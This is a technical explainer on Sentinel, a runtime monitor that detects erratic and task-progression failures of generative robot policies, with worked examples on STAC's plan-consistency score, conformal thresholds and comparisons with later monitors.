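# Sentinel: detecting failures of generative robot policies while they run

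## What problem does Sentinel address, and why does it divide failures into two kinds?

Sentinel is a runtime monitor for robots, a program that watches a robot's learned controller as it runs and raises an alarm when the controller seems to be failing. Agia, Sinha and colleagues, of Stanford University and NVIDIA Research, presented it at the Conference on Robot Learning in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024). These controllers learn by copying demonstrations. They work well in conditions like those they trained in but unpredictably elsewhere, and nobody can list in advance all the ways they may fail. Sentinel therefore uses only recordings of the robot succeeding and a written description of its task, and needs no examples of failure.

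### How the robots learn

In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task, often by steering the robot remotely, and a neural network learns to reproduce their actions. The resulting program, called a policy, turns what the robot senses into actions. Suppose a robot must carry a cup across a table with a vase in the middle, and some demonstrators pass the vase on the left and others on the right. A network trained to minimise squared error will learn the average of the demonstrated actions, which runs into the vase. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, call actions multimodal when the valid choices for the same observation fall into separate groups with a gap between them. The average of such actions typically lies in that gap.

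A generative policy avoids averaging the demonstrated actions by learning their distribution and drawing a sample from it. Agia and colleagues worked with diffusion policies, which Chi, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Diffusion Policy* (2023). During training, a program adds random noise to demonstrated movements, and the network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy movement and the robot's observation. When the policy runs, it starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the estimated noise, 100 times in Sentinel's experiments, until a clean movement remains. The resulting path can pass the vase on the left or the right, depending on the random noise it started from.

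Each sample is an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. In one of Sentinel's test tasks, closing a box, the policy predicted 16 actions at a time, about three seconds of movement. The robot executed the first four, and then the policy predicted 16 new ones from a fresh observation, so twelve actions of every chunk overlapped with the next chunk. Chi and colleagues explain that predicting whole sequences helps because a policy that samples every action separately may pick left at one moment and right at the next, making the robot jitter in front of the vase. Sampling a chunk's actions together makes this much less likely within the chunk, but it can still happen between chunks because each one is a new sample. Normally, once the cup is well to the left, the next chunk continues left because all the demonstrations that passed through that position did. In a situation unlike any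 demonstration, the policy lacks this guidance, and successive chunks may conflict. STAC, Sentinel's detector for such behaviour, measures how much the predictions for the overlapping actions differ.

The method could be used with many policies. According to Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, nearly every large robot policy of recent years predicts chunks. But a policy that executes each chunk to its end leaves no overlap to compare.

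Researchers disagree about how often policies really vary between distinct options (multimodality). Chi and colleagues report that in Push-T, a benchmark where the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, their policy went round the block on the left and on the right equally often. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, drew many samples from a policy at a symmetrical position of this kind and found that all of them went to one side. When they replaced the random sample with the average of 64 samples, the success rate fell only from 97% to 95%. Such a small drop would be unlikely if the samples were split between two separate plans. Their policies were flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models. Datres and colleagues likewise found little multimodality in the standard simulated benchmarks, although it did matter in a physical task with two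 valid options.

The choice between left and right thus illustrates erratic behaviour well, but it is probably not the usual cause. In Sentinel's own experiments, the policy tended to fail erratically at closing a box, for example by colliding with the box or its lids, even though Agia and colleagues class that task as having little multimodality.

### Why it is not enough to detect unfamiliar inputs

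Policies learn from few examples. The policy for the box task learned from 50 demonstrations by a scripted program, and the policy for a task in which a real robot pushes a chair under a table learned from 15 videos of people. Training does not determine what the network will output in situations outside these examples. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes the same weakness in today's vision-language-action models, which are large policies that follow written instructions across many tasks. These models remain highly sensitive to lighting, the shape and position of objects, and even the wording of an instruction.

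Errors also build up over a rollout, which is one complete attempt at the task. A slightly wrong action takes the robot to a position that no demonstrator visited, where its next prediction is worse, and it strays further. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that even if the physical system is stable by itself and the expert keeps it stable, a policy that copies the expert one action at a time can let errors grow exponentially, while sufficiently long chunks of actions keep them bounded. The proof assumes a stable system, which may not hold for a robot pushing a chair. Agia and colleagues saw this drift in practice. When they set STAC's alarm threshold from the policy's training demonstrations instead of its own successful rollouts, false alarms rose significantly, which they attributed to the policy's larger errors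 in the states it reaches by itself.

An alarm for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data, is too simple a safeguard, as Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) explain in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*. A model can err on rare inputs even when conditions have not changed, because a finite training set contains few examples of them. An unusual input also may or may not affect whether the whole robot still does its job over time, which is what matters.

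Sentinel's experiments support this. In one set of trials, the box-closing policy succeeded in 91% of rollouts with boxes of familiar proportions, and the other 9% failed even though nothing was new. With boxes scaled beyond the range of the demonstrations, it still succeeded in 41%. Detectors that compare the robot's observations with familiar ones raised an alarm for every unfamiliar box, which would have stopped all of those successes. Novelty did predict failure well when the robot had to cover an object with a cloth. When the object lay in an unfamiliar place, only 3% of rollouts succeeded.

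Unfamiliarity is therefore useful evidence, but it should be combined with other evidence. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor called FIPER that raises an alarm only if both the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are uncertain. It still predicted 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms than a version that reacted to either sign alone. Agia and colleagues looked at what the policy does rather than at its inputs.

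### What the monitor has to decide

At each moment *t* of a rollout, the monitor receives the record so far, τₜ = (s₀, a₀, …, sₜ), where each *s* is a state the robot has observed and each *a* is an action the policy has sampled. From this record alone, it must compute *f*(τₜ) → {ok, failure}, a prediction of whether the policy will fail if it continues until the time limit. It should give the right answer as early as possible. Its builders may tune it on a small calibration set of successful rollouts, 50 for each simulated task and ten for the real robot. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) states the problem in almost the same form.

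Failure means that the policy does not complete the task within the time limit. Each task has its own test of completion.

| Task | Completed when | Time limit | How the policy tended to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (simulated) | the T-shaped block overlaps its target by more than 90% | 300 steps | the block settles on the target in the wrong orientation |
| Close Box (simulated) | all three lids are shut | 24 seconds | the robots collide with the box or its lids |
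| Cover Object (simulated) | the cloth covers more than 75% of the object | 13 seconds | the robots release the cloth before they reach the object |
| Push Chair (real) | the seat is properly under the table | end of the rollout | the chair rotates away to one side |

With this definition, the researchers don't need to mark the exact moment a rollout went wrong. A robot that misses the cup on its first attempt has not failed, since it may try again. Strictly speaking, no rollout has failed until its time is up, so any earlier alarm is a forecast. Yet Agia and colleagues say that Sentinel is not meant to predict failures before they occur. Both statements can be true because Sentinel looks for contradictory plans and a lack of progress on the task. These signs appear when the rollout is already going badly, though often well before the deadline.

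The true positive rate is the share of failed rollouts in which the monitor raises an alarm at any point. The true negative rate is the share of successful rollouts in which it raises none, and the false alarm rate is one minus the true negative rate. Detection time runs from the start of a failed rollout to the first alarm. These figures mean little in isolation, since a monitor that always raised an alarm at the first step would have a perfect true positive rate and the shortest possible detection time, but a true negative rate of zero. Because the label applies to the whole rollout, a lucky alarm in a failed rollout before anything has gone wrong also counts as much as one that detects the actual mistake.

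### Erratic failures and task progression failures

Agia and colleagues sort failures by how the policy behaves over time. In an erratic failure, successive plans contradict one another. For example, a robot carrying a cup past a vase might swing left, then right, and hit the vase. In a task progression failure, the policy acts consistently but fails to complete the task. The robot might pass the vase smoothly but put the cup down in the wrong place, or stop halfway and stay there until time runs out.

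They give each kind its own detector because they consider it extremely difficult to design a single one that captures such different failures. The split also lets each detector work at its own speed. Erratic movement can knock things over, endanger people or leave the robot in a position from which it is hard to recover, so the alarm must come within moments. Lack of progress takes longer to recognize, because a slow robot and a stuck robot look alike at first, but it usually does little harm in the meantime. A vision-language model that examines video of the robot and takes many seconds to answer is therefore fast enough to detect it. The two detectors also need different information. Contradictory plans can be detected from the policy's output without any knowledge of the task, but recognizing that a cup is in the wrong place requires knowing where it belongs.

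Consistent failures tend to be less urgent than erratic ones, but some are just as urgent. A policy can be perfectly consistent while it lowers a full cup over the edge of the table or drives straight at a person it never learned to avoid. Such failures count as task progression failures, so Sentinel would leave them to its slower detector, even though they need an alarm as quickly as any erratic failure.

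*Guardian* (2025), a vision-language system for detecting failures in manipulation, distinguishes planning errors, in which the robot splits the task into the wrong steps, from execution errors, in which it does not complete a step. This distinction helps locate the fault for repair, but it requires a policy that works from an explicit list of steps, which a diffusion policy does not have. Agia and colleagues instead divide failures by what a monitor can measure from outside.

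They also defined one kind as the complement of the other, so every failed rollout is either inconsistent or consistent. Even so, they concede that the two categories "may not be exhaustive", and Agia repeats the sentence unchanged in the dissertation of March 2026. The concession makes sense if engineers are supposed to use the categories to work out which detector will work. "Consistent but unsuccessful" covers whatever STAC is not designed to find, and there is no guarantee that a vision-language model will recognise all of it. For example, a camera may not show that a lid is a few millimetres short of closed or that a grip is too weak to hold, and the policy's plans may still agree perfectly.

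Some harm also belongs to neither kind of failure because the definition of failure does not cover it. Agia and colleagues mention a policy that damages the lids of a box while closing it. The lids are shut in time, so the rollout counts as a success. They advise against using such rollouts for calibration, since the monitor would then treat the damage as normal, and they removed by hand successful rollouts with unacceptable behaviour such as jitter. But they labelled the test rollouts by task completion alone, so an alarm raised while the robot was crushing a lid would have counted as false if the box ended up closed. The monitor is thus calibrated to a stricter standard of behaviour than the one used to score it, and the published rates do not measure how well it prevents damage.

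The boundary between the two kinds is also blurred. A robot that acts erratically until its time runs out has, by the definition of failure, also made too little progress, and a policy may be erratic for two seconds and then stall for twenty. Agia and colleagues describe task progression failures as undetectable by STAC, but they sorted their tests by the kind of failure each condition mostly produces and did not classify each rollout. In the tests chosen for task progression failures, STAC caught 12% of the failures with the cloth and 65% of those with the box, so the box trials must have contained a good deal of inconsistent behaviour. Conversely, PushT serves as a test for STAC, although a block that comes to rest in the wrong orientation sounds like a clear case of consistent failure.

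This overlap does not harm the monitor in use, because Sentinel stops the robot as soon as either detector raises an alarm, so a failure with features of both kinds has two chances of being detected. The overlap does affect how the results should be read, because a detection rate for "erratic failures" covers all the failures that occurred under one set of test conditions, whatever their kind.

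## How does Sentinel detect erratic behaviour?

STAC compares the overlapping parts of successive action chunks. If the policy predicts *h* actions and executes *k* of them before predicting again, successive chunks overlap for *h* − *k* steps. In PushT, *h* is 16 and *k* is 8. One chunk covers steps 0 to 15, the robot executes steps 0 to 7, and the next chunk covers steps 8 to 23, so the policy predicts steps 8 to 15 twice. In the other three tasks, *k* is 4 and the overlap is 12 steps.

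Sentinel compares the distributions from which successive chunks are sampled, rather than the individual samples, because two samples may differ widely by chance when left and right are both good options. It cannot calculate these distributions exactly, since that would require averaging over every path that the noise removal might take and over all the actions outside the overlap. Instead, the policy generates a batch of chunks in parallel at each prediction. The batch holds 32 chunks in Close Box and Cover Object, and 256 in PushT and Push Chair, where the actions are more multimodal and a small batch would represent the options poorly.

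After each new prediction, the monitor does the following:

1. It takes the overlapping part of every chunk in the old batch and in the new one, leaving out the commands that open or close the gripper.
2. It calculates the distance *D* between the two batches.
3. It adds this distance to a running total.
4. It raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold γ.

Let *Pᵢ* be the old distribution over the overlapping actions at the *i*-th comparison, and *Qᵢ* the new one. The score after *j* comparisons is

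ηⱼ = *D*(*P*₁, *Q*₁) + *D*(*P*₂, *Q*₂) + … + *D*(*Pⱼ*, *Qⱼ*)

### Why a change of plan might signal failure

The central hypothesis is that large distances correlate with later failure. Agia and colleagues liken a policy that plans ahead to one with an internal model of the world. To predict good actions for step 8 at step 0, the policy must implicitly forecast where the T-shaped block will be by then. If the forecast is right, the observation at step 8 adds no new information, and the new plan should fall within the old one. If the block is larger than any in the demonstrations and turns less than usual, the forecast is wrong and the new plan may differ from the old one.

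The correlation can fail in both directions. When a person moves the block, the forecast becomes wrong, and even a good policy should change its plan. Agia and colleagues suggest predicting more often in surroundings that change, so that the two predictions are closer together in time. Conversely, the distances may stay small throughout a task progression failure.

### Measuring the distance between two plans

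In simulation, Sentinel measures distance by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This starts from a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two action sequences *x* and *y*:

κ(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / β)

Identical sequences have a similarity of 1, and the value falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth β determines how quickly it falls. If *x* and *x*′ are samples from the old prediction *P*, and *y* and *y*′ are samples from the new prediction *Q*, then

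*D*(*P*, *Q*) = E[κ(*x*, *x*′)] + E[κ(*y*, *y*′)] − 2 E[κ(*x*, *y*)]

where E stands for the average over the samples. (Strictly, this is the square of the MMD.) The formula compares the similarity within each batch with the similarity between the batches. If both batches come from the same distribution, these are equal and the distance is zero, apart from sampling error.

Suppose an action is a single number, the good options are −1 (left) and +1 (right), and β is 1, so the kernel is exp(−(*x* − *y*)²). Two equal actions have a similarity of 1, and two opposite actions have one of e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. In a batch that splits evenly between left and right, the average similarity is (1 + 0.018) / 2 = 0.509.

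- If an even split follows an even split, the distance is 0.509 + 0.509 − 2 × 0.509 = 0, although a single sample from one batch may differ by 2 from a single sample from the other.
- If all the old samples go left and all the new ones go right, the distance is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.018 = 1.96.
- If the old samples split evenly and all the new ones go left, the distance is 0.509 + 1 − 2 × 0.509 = 0.49.

In the last case, the policy has done nothing wrong by choosing one of two open sides. But the choice adds a quarter as much to the score as a complete reversal. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* likewise criticises STAC for typically treating the moment when a policy decides between options as one of high uncertainty.

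Agia and colleagues also tried two versions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution accounts for samples from another. The monitor first turns each batch into a smooth density by placing a small bell curve on every sample. The forward version then averages over the new samples, and it is large when the policy plans something that was improbable under its old plan. The reverse version averages over the old samples, and it is large when the policy has dropped an option it had before. The real-robot test used the reverse version. Applied to the same example, with the same kernel as the bell curve, the three measures give these values:

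| Old plan | New plan | MMD | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| half left, half right | half left, half right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| half left, half right | all left | 0.49 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| all left | half left, half right | 0.49 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| all left | all right | 1.96 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

MMD is symmetrical, so a policy that settles on one option gets the same score as one that becomes undecided. The forward divergence fits the hypothesis better, because the hypothesis only requires the old plan to contain the new one. With this measure, settling on an option scores a sixth as much as a full reversal, and becoming undecided scores a third as much. In the experiments, however, the three measures performed about equally well.

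FIPER, the monitor from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, avoids the problem by measuring how scattered the samples are within a single prediction. It sorts them into small cells and calculates their entropy, which is low when the samples gather in a few places, so the score falls when the policy settles on the left. But if all the samples go left at one prediction and right at the next, the entropy is zero both times, so this measure alone would miss the contradiction that STAC is meant to detect.

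The score also depends on the bandwidth, β. With β at 100, the complete reversal in the example would score only 0.08. If β were far too small, even samples within one batch would count as unlike each other, and the comparison would provide little information. Agia and colleagues derived β from the typical distance between samples (the median heuristic) for PushT and Push Chair, and used a fixed value for the other two tasks.

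Real chunks also contain many numbers, not just one. In Close Box, each sample has 144, because it gives six velocity components for each of two arms over 12 steps. A batch of 32 samples can't accurately describe a distribution with that many dimensions, so the distance is a rough estimate. For detection, it only has to be reliably larger in failing rollouts than in successful ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), which tests STAC against a newer method, simplifies the comparison by computing MMD on the position components only, with batches of 128 in PushT and 32 elsewhere.

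### From distances to an alarm

Adding up the distances can reveal a robot that jitters slightly throughout a rollout, even if no single distance stands out. It also reveals a policy that changes its plan more often than usual. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* reports that its monitor raised false alarms in most successful rollouts when it evaluated each step separately, which supports combining many steps.

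To set the threshold γ, Agia and colleagues collect *M* successful rollouts, record the final score of each, and choose a value near the top of these scores, aiming for a false alarm rate δ of 5%. They justify this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives guarantees from past scores without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution.

If a new successful rollout takes place under the same conditions as the calibration rollouts and independently of them, its final score is equally likely to take any of the *M* + 1 places in a ranking of all the scores. In the theorem, γ is the calibration score whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (*M* + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. The new rollout's final score therefore exceeds γ with probability at most δ.

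So far this covers only the final score, whereas the monitor checks the score after every prediction. The rest of the proof is short:

1. A distance is never negative, so the score never falls.
2. If the score exceeds γ at any moment, it therefore still exceeds γ at the end.
3. The probability of a false alarm at any time in the rollout thus equals the probability that the final score exceeds γ, which is at most δ.

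Calibrating on whole rollouts also lets Sentinel treat each rollout as an independent sample. It could not treat individual steps this way, because the steps within a rollout depend on one another.

The paper does not work out the ranks for its own experiments, but they follow from the theorem. With 50 calibration rollouts, 51 × 0.95 is 48.45, so the threshold is the 49th smallest score and the bound is 2/51, or about 4%. With the ten rollouts of the real-robot test, 11 × 0.95 is 10.45, so the threshold would have to be the 11th smallest of ten scores, and no finite threshold can guarantee 5%. The largest of the ten scores guarantees only 1/11, or about 9%, and a 5% guarantee needs at least 19 rollouts. The main text describes the threshold more simply as the 95th percentile. If that percentile is interpolated between the two largest of ten scores, as common statistical software does, the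 theorem supports a bound of only 2/11, or 18%.

Agia and colleagues note that these bounds are also averages over all possible calibration sets. A particular set may contain unusually low scores and give a threshold that is too low. By the same theory, about 28% of calibration sets with 50 rollouts would give an actual false alarm rate above 5%, though only about 3% would give one above 10%. With ten rollouts and the largest score as the threshold, about one set in nine would give a rate above 20%.

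The first step of the proof may also not strictly apply to KL divergence, because an estimate from samples can be negative and the score could then fall during a rollout. For example, if half the old samples lie at −0.5, half at +0.5 and all the new ones at 0, the reverse estimate with β = 1 is about −0.13. MMD avoids this problem if the averages include all pairs of samples, since it then can't be negative. A simple fix for KL divergence is to calibrate on the highest score that each rollout reached rather than on its final score, as FIPER does for one of its thresholds.

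### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the monitor detects failures. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Agia and colleagues explain that guaranteeing detection would require examples of failure, which they chose to do without. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether high scores accompany failure.

The guarantee also does not cover successes in unfamiliar conditions. If a robot changes plan several times but would still succeed in closing a box of unusual size, the monitor may well stop it, because the calibration set contained no such rollout. This is a serious gap, because unfamiliar conditions are the main reason for having a monitor. The guarantee does not cover the vision-language model either, so it does not bound the false alarm rate of Sentinel as a whole.

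Even in familiar conditions, the guarantee covers only rollouts like those in the calibration set. The researchers removed rollouts that succeeded with jitter from that set, so the guarantee does not cover new rollouts of that kind.

The same condition explains why calibrating on the training demonstrations causes extra false alarms. The policy learned from the states in these demonstrations, so its predictions there should be unusually consistent and the scores low, which makes the threshold too low for the policy's own rollouts. Collecting separate successful rollouts takes time, but the theorem requires calibration data from the policy's own behaviour.

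### Does a long rollout raise the score by itself?

Every comparison adds to the score, so longer rollouts tend to score higher. Successful rollouts can end as soon as the task is complete, while failed ones generally run to the time limit. STAC may therefore detect some failures only because they last longer.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose an ordinary comparison adds 0.15 to the score, and the slowest successful rollouts take 20 comparisons, so the threshold is 3. A robot that is stuck, but whose plans vary no more than usual, passes the threshold at the 21st comparison, so STAC acts as a timer in this case. Now suppose the policy completely reverses its plan at the second comparison, which adds 1.96, and then behaves normally. The score passes 3 only at the eighth comparison. With a comparison every 0.8 seconds, as in Close Box, the alarm comes almost five seconds after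 the reversal. The same reversal at the twelfth comparison would trigger the alarm at once. A running total is therefore least sensitive at the start of a rollout, even though an early collision can do as much harm as a late one.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* tested the effect of rollout length by comparing running totals with sums over a sliding window of recent predictions. Running totals could increase accuracy, but they detected failures much later. They also did much better on tasks where failed rollouts lasted far longer than successful ones, and the paper concludes that they recognise failures "primarily due to their greater length".

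That conclusion is probably too strong for STAC in general. Agia and colleagues plotted the scores over time and found that they grew faster in failing rollouts, which length cannot explain. In Cover Object, STAC missed most failures even though the score could accumulate until the time limit. How much length contributes probably depends on the task, particularly on how long its successful rollouts take.

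A timer that raises an alarm when a rollout lasts longer than nearly all successful ones would help separate the two effects, but Agia and colleagues did not include one among their baselines. They did sum the scores of the competing statistical detectors in the same way, so all of these could benefit from a rollout's length, and the comparison between them is fairer than the absolute detection rates might suggest.

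Later monitors reduce the influence of rollout length in two ways. FIPER uses a sliding window that drops old distances, so a slow but normal rollout does not keep approaching the threshold, though this may cause more false alarms. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* varies the threshold over time, so that the monitor compares a score with what is normal at that stage of a rollout. The threshold can be low at the beginning, when successful rollouts have low scores, so the monitor can respond sooner to an early contradiction.

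## How well does inconsistency predict failure?

Agia and colleagues tested STAC on erratic failures in two simulated tasks. In PushT, the robot slides a flat T-shaped block onto a target. The policy learned from 200 demonstrations and controls only the velocity of the robot's tip in two dimensions. In Close Box, two robot arms on mobile bases fold in a box's side lids and then its back lid, and the policy controls 14 quantities at once. To provoke failures, the researchers changed the size and proportions of the block and the box beyond the range of the demonstrations. They recorded the rollouts first, then ran every detector on the same recordings.

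### Results on the original tasks

In PushT, STAC was the only detector with a balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) above 90%. The spread of the sampled actions predicted failure poorly, because both successful and failing policies had several good ways to push the block. A detector based on embeddings, a neural network's numerical summaries of what the robot sees, did surprisingly well because unfamiliar blocks happened to coincide with failure.

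STAC detected fewer failures when the robot executed fewer actions (*k*) before predicting again. It detected 95% of failures with *k* at 8, 78% at 4 and 61% at 2, while the true negative rate stayed above 95%. Agia and colleagues explain that little changes within two steps, so the policy makes consecutive predictions from nearly the same observation, and they agree even if the policy is about to fail. They advise predicting more often in changing surroundings, but doing so also weakens the signal. Chunk length mattered less. In Close Box, accuracy was 93% with chunks of 8 or 12 actions and 98% with the usual 16.

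The main Close Box test combined familiar and unfamiliar boxes:

| Detector | Failures detected | Successes with unfamiliar boxes that caused no alarm | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC with MMD | 99% | 93% | 96% |
| Reconstruction from the previous observation | 92% | 100% | 95% |
| Diffusion loss | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| Distance to the closest new sample | 100% | 27% | 85% |
| Image embeddings | 100% | 0% | 79% |
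| Spread of the sampled actions | 26% | 100% | 72% |

STAC stopped only 7% of the successes with unfamiliar boxes, although its guarantee does not extend to them.

Two of the baselines, diffusion loss and reconstruction, came close to STAC. The diffusion loss adds noise to an action the policy has sampled and measures how well the policy's network estimates that noise. A large error suggests that the policy is in an unfamiliar situation. Reconstruction also adds noise to a newly sampled plan, but then has the policy remove it using the *previous* observation. If the result differs greatly from the new plan, the policy would probably not have made that plan a moment earlier. This also tests consistency over time, but it takes more computation because the policy must repeat the noise removal several times.

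The Close Box results therefore do not show that a monitor needs a statistical distance between batches, because the diffusion loss, which does not compare successive plans, was only two percentage points behind. The evidence for the statistical distance comes from PushT, where these baselines did worse, and from the detector that compared the plan the robot was following with the most similar new sample. That detector raised false alarms in 73% of successes with unfamiliar boxes, and in PushT it did worse than the best baselines that ignore time. STAC also works with any policy that samples overlapping chunks, whereas the diffusion loss works only with diffusion policies.

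### How much of the result comes from longer rollouts?

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* provides a direct check on the effect of rollout length, since it applied STAC to the PushT rollouts that Agia and colleagues published. Its version of STAC summed only the last 15 distances. It detected 49% of failures instead of 95%, with a true negative rate of 93%.

The lengths of the rollouts suggest why. They averaged 31 predictions, with a limit of 38, and only about a third succeeded. If every failure ran to the limit, the successes averaged about 18 predictions, so a failed rollout had roughly twice as many distances to add up. Part of the drop may also come from small inconsistencies that a running total includes but a window drops. But accumulation over longer rollouts clearly contributed a lot to the original figure of 95%. Even with the window, STAC's balanced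 accuracy of 71% equalled that of FIPER, the paper's own monitor, while the detectors that looked only at observations reached at most 58%.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, which presents a monitor called FAIL-Detect, kept the running total when it tested STAC. The tests used batches of 256 chunks on four simulated tasks, such as placing a square nut on a peg. To create unfamiliar conditions, the researchers moved the camera up by 10 cm during the rollout. They compared nine methods on two measures of accuracy in eight settings. In these 16 comparisons, STAC was in the top three nine times and came first four times. Only FAIL-Detect's preferred score, which measures how unusual the observations are, came first more often.

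But STAC's alarms came very late. With the nut and an unmoved camera, successful rollouts took 151 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 20, while STAC took 352 steps on average to detect a failure. A timer set to 211 steps, three standard deviations above the average success, would have caught failures much sooner and would probably have stopped few successes. The delay is odd, because a failing robot whose plans vary as much as usual should pass the threshold soon after the slowest successes end. Perhaps the failing robots' plans varied less than usual, for instance because they had dropped the nut and stopped moving. Or the calibration rollouts may have continued after the task was complete, which would have raised the threshold.

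The researchers also tested STAC with a threshold that changes over time. The alarms came earlier in all eight settings, and for the nut the average fell to 119 steps. Weighted accuracy, which gives more weight to the rarer outcome, doubled there from 0.38 to 0.76. It rose in five settings but fell in the other three, once from 0.72 to 0.46. So the plans in some tasks, but not all, contained an early sign of failure that the fixed threshold had missed.

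### Does the signal carry over to large policies?

*SAFE* (2025) tested STAC on vision-language-action models in two simulators, LIBERO and SimplerEnv. In LIBERO, a rollout ends when the robot succeeds, so a detector could identify failures perfectly just by counting time. To remove this advantage, the researchers took every score at the length of the task's shortest rollout. They used ten long household tasks in LIBERO, with 50 rollouts of each, and held out three of the tasks as "unseen".

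They report ROC-AUC, which needs no alarm threshold. If one picks a failed and a successful rollout at random, it is the probability, in per cent, that the failed one has the higher score. A perfect detector scores 100 and a coin toss 50. Each cell gives the result for seen tasks and then for unseen ones:

| Detector | π₀-FAST on LIBERO | π₀ on LIBERO | π₀ (reproduction) on SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
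| STAC, ten samples | 83 / 85 | 47 / 48 | 61 / 62 |
| STAC, one sample | 85 / 81 | 68 / 69 | 69 / 70 |
| Spread of ten samples | 77 / 75 | 77 / 75 | 68 / 68 |
| SAFE (LSTM version) | 93 / 84 | 77 / 71 | 89 / 80 |

The two policies tested on LIBERO are related, but π₀-FAST outputs actions as discrete tokens, while π₀ generates continuous movements with a flow model. STAC separated failures from successes well for π₀-FAST but did no better than chance for π₀. The π₀-FAST result did not depend on rollout length, and it is better evidence for STAC's central hypothesis than the original experiments.

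Several differences make the comparison with SAFE uneven. SAFE is a small network that takes the policy's internal features as input. It learns from both successful and failed rollouts, whereas Sentinel deliberately uses no failed ones. STAC used ten samples instead of 32 or 256, and a fixed kernel bandwidth of 1, although Agia and colleagues chose the bandwidth for each task. The results also varied a lot with the choice of tasks. On unseen tasks with π₀, STAC's standard deviation was 21 points. But the small number of samples cannot fully explain STAC's scores, because it averaged 63 on seen tasks and 65 on unseen tasks, while the version with a single sample averaged 74 on both.

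On a physical robot arm with 13 tasks, where all rollouts of a task had the same length, the single-sample version scored only 45 on seen tasks and 38 on unseen ones. Other detectors also scored poorly there, and the best reached 64 on unseen tasks.

How a policy fails explains part of the difference. According to *SAFE*, π₀-FAST mostly failed on LIBERO because its actions became unstable and the arms moved into strange positions, which is the behaviour STAC is designed to detect. On SimplerEnv, the policy sometimes missed its grasp and went on to "place" an object it was not holding, so its plan was wrong but consistent. *FailureSpot* (2026) also reports failures in which successive chunks were highly similar.

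### Why can one sample work better than many?

Agia and colleagues compare whole batches so that harmless variation between good options does not count as inconsistency. A comparison of single samples does count it. If an action is one number, the old plan has mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², and the new plan has mean μ₂ and variance σ₂², then the expected squared difference between one old sample *x* and one new sample *y* is

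E[(*x* − *y*)²] = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + σ₁² + σ₂²

The first term measures how far the plan has moved, and the other two measure how uncertain each plan was. If both plans have the same distribution, the statistical distance is zero, but a single sample from each may still lie far apart if that distribution is wide.

A statistical distance discounts the spread in a policy's actions, and whether this helps depends on what the spread reflects. In PushT, it often reflects several good routes, so discounting it prevents false alarms. For π₀ on LIBERO, the spread itself predicted failure, with a ROC-AUC of 77 on seen tasks, and a statistical distance discards this information. Most of the signal came from the commands that open or close the gripper, which Sentinel's version of STAC ignores. The spread of the arm's movements through space had a ROC-AUC of only 49.

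This explanation also fits much of what Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, found with two other vision-language-action models, X-VLA and π₀.₅. They tested detectors on six physical tasks, with about 80 rollouts per policy. One of their own detectors, action chunk consistency (ACC), uses a single sample per prediction. It measures the average difference between the overlapping positions in successive chunks and divides it by the robot's speed, because a given mismatch matters more in slow, precise work. It then smooths the result:

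new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × current difference

A single change of plan therefore has little effect, but repeated changes raise the score. Unlike STAC's total, this score can fall again and does not grow just because a rollout is long.

The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve for three of the tasks. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the true positive rate. A perfect detector scores 1, and a random detector's score equals the share of rollouts that failed, so the values are best compared within a row. Entropy is FIPER's measure of scatter within one prediction.

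| Task | Policy | STAC | Entropy | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks (high precision) | X-VLA | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Blocks (high precision) | π₀.₅ | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Drawer (many stages) | X-VLA | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Drawer (many stages) | π₀.₅ | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Cups (several valid options) | X-VLA | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Cups (several valid options) | π₀.₅ | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

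With X-VLA on Blocks and Drawer, STAC did very badly, although ACC did well on the same rollouts. Successive chunks did disagree when the policy was failing, but STAC's score did not reflect this. Entropy was high in the same failures, so the useful information was probably in the spread that STAC subtracts. With π₀.₅, by contrast, STAC did better than entropy on all three tasks. STAC's best result was on Cups, where people had demonstrated several different solutions, the situation it was designed for.

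Two results do not fit. In Close Box, the spread of the samples detected only 26% of failures, although that task offers few alternatives, so uncertainty is not always a warning sign either. STAC also did poorly on two of FIPER's tasks, detecting 9% of failures when a robot had to push two blocks into matching boxes and 35% when it had to stack blocks. FIPER attributes this to multimodal actions. That may be partly right, but PushT and Cups also offer several options, and STAC did comparatively well on both. STAC also had less to compare in the pushing and stacking tasks, because successive chunks overlapped by only four steps instead of eight or twelve, and the batches held 32 samples.

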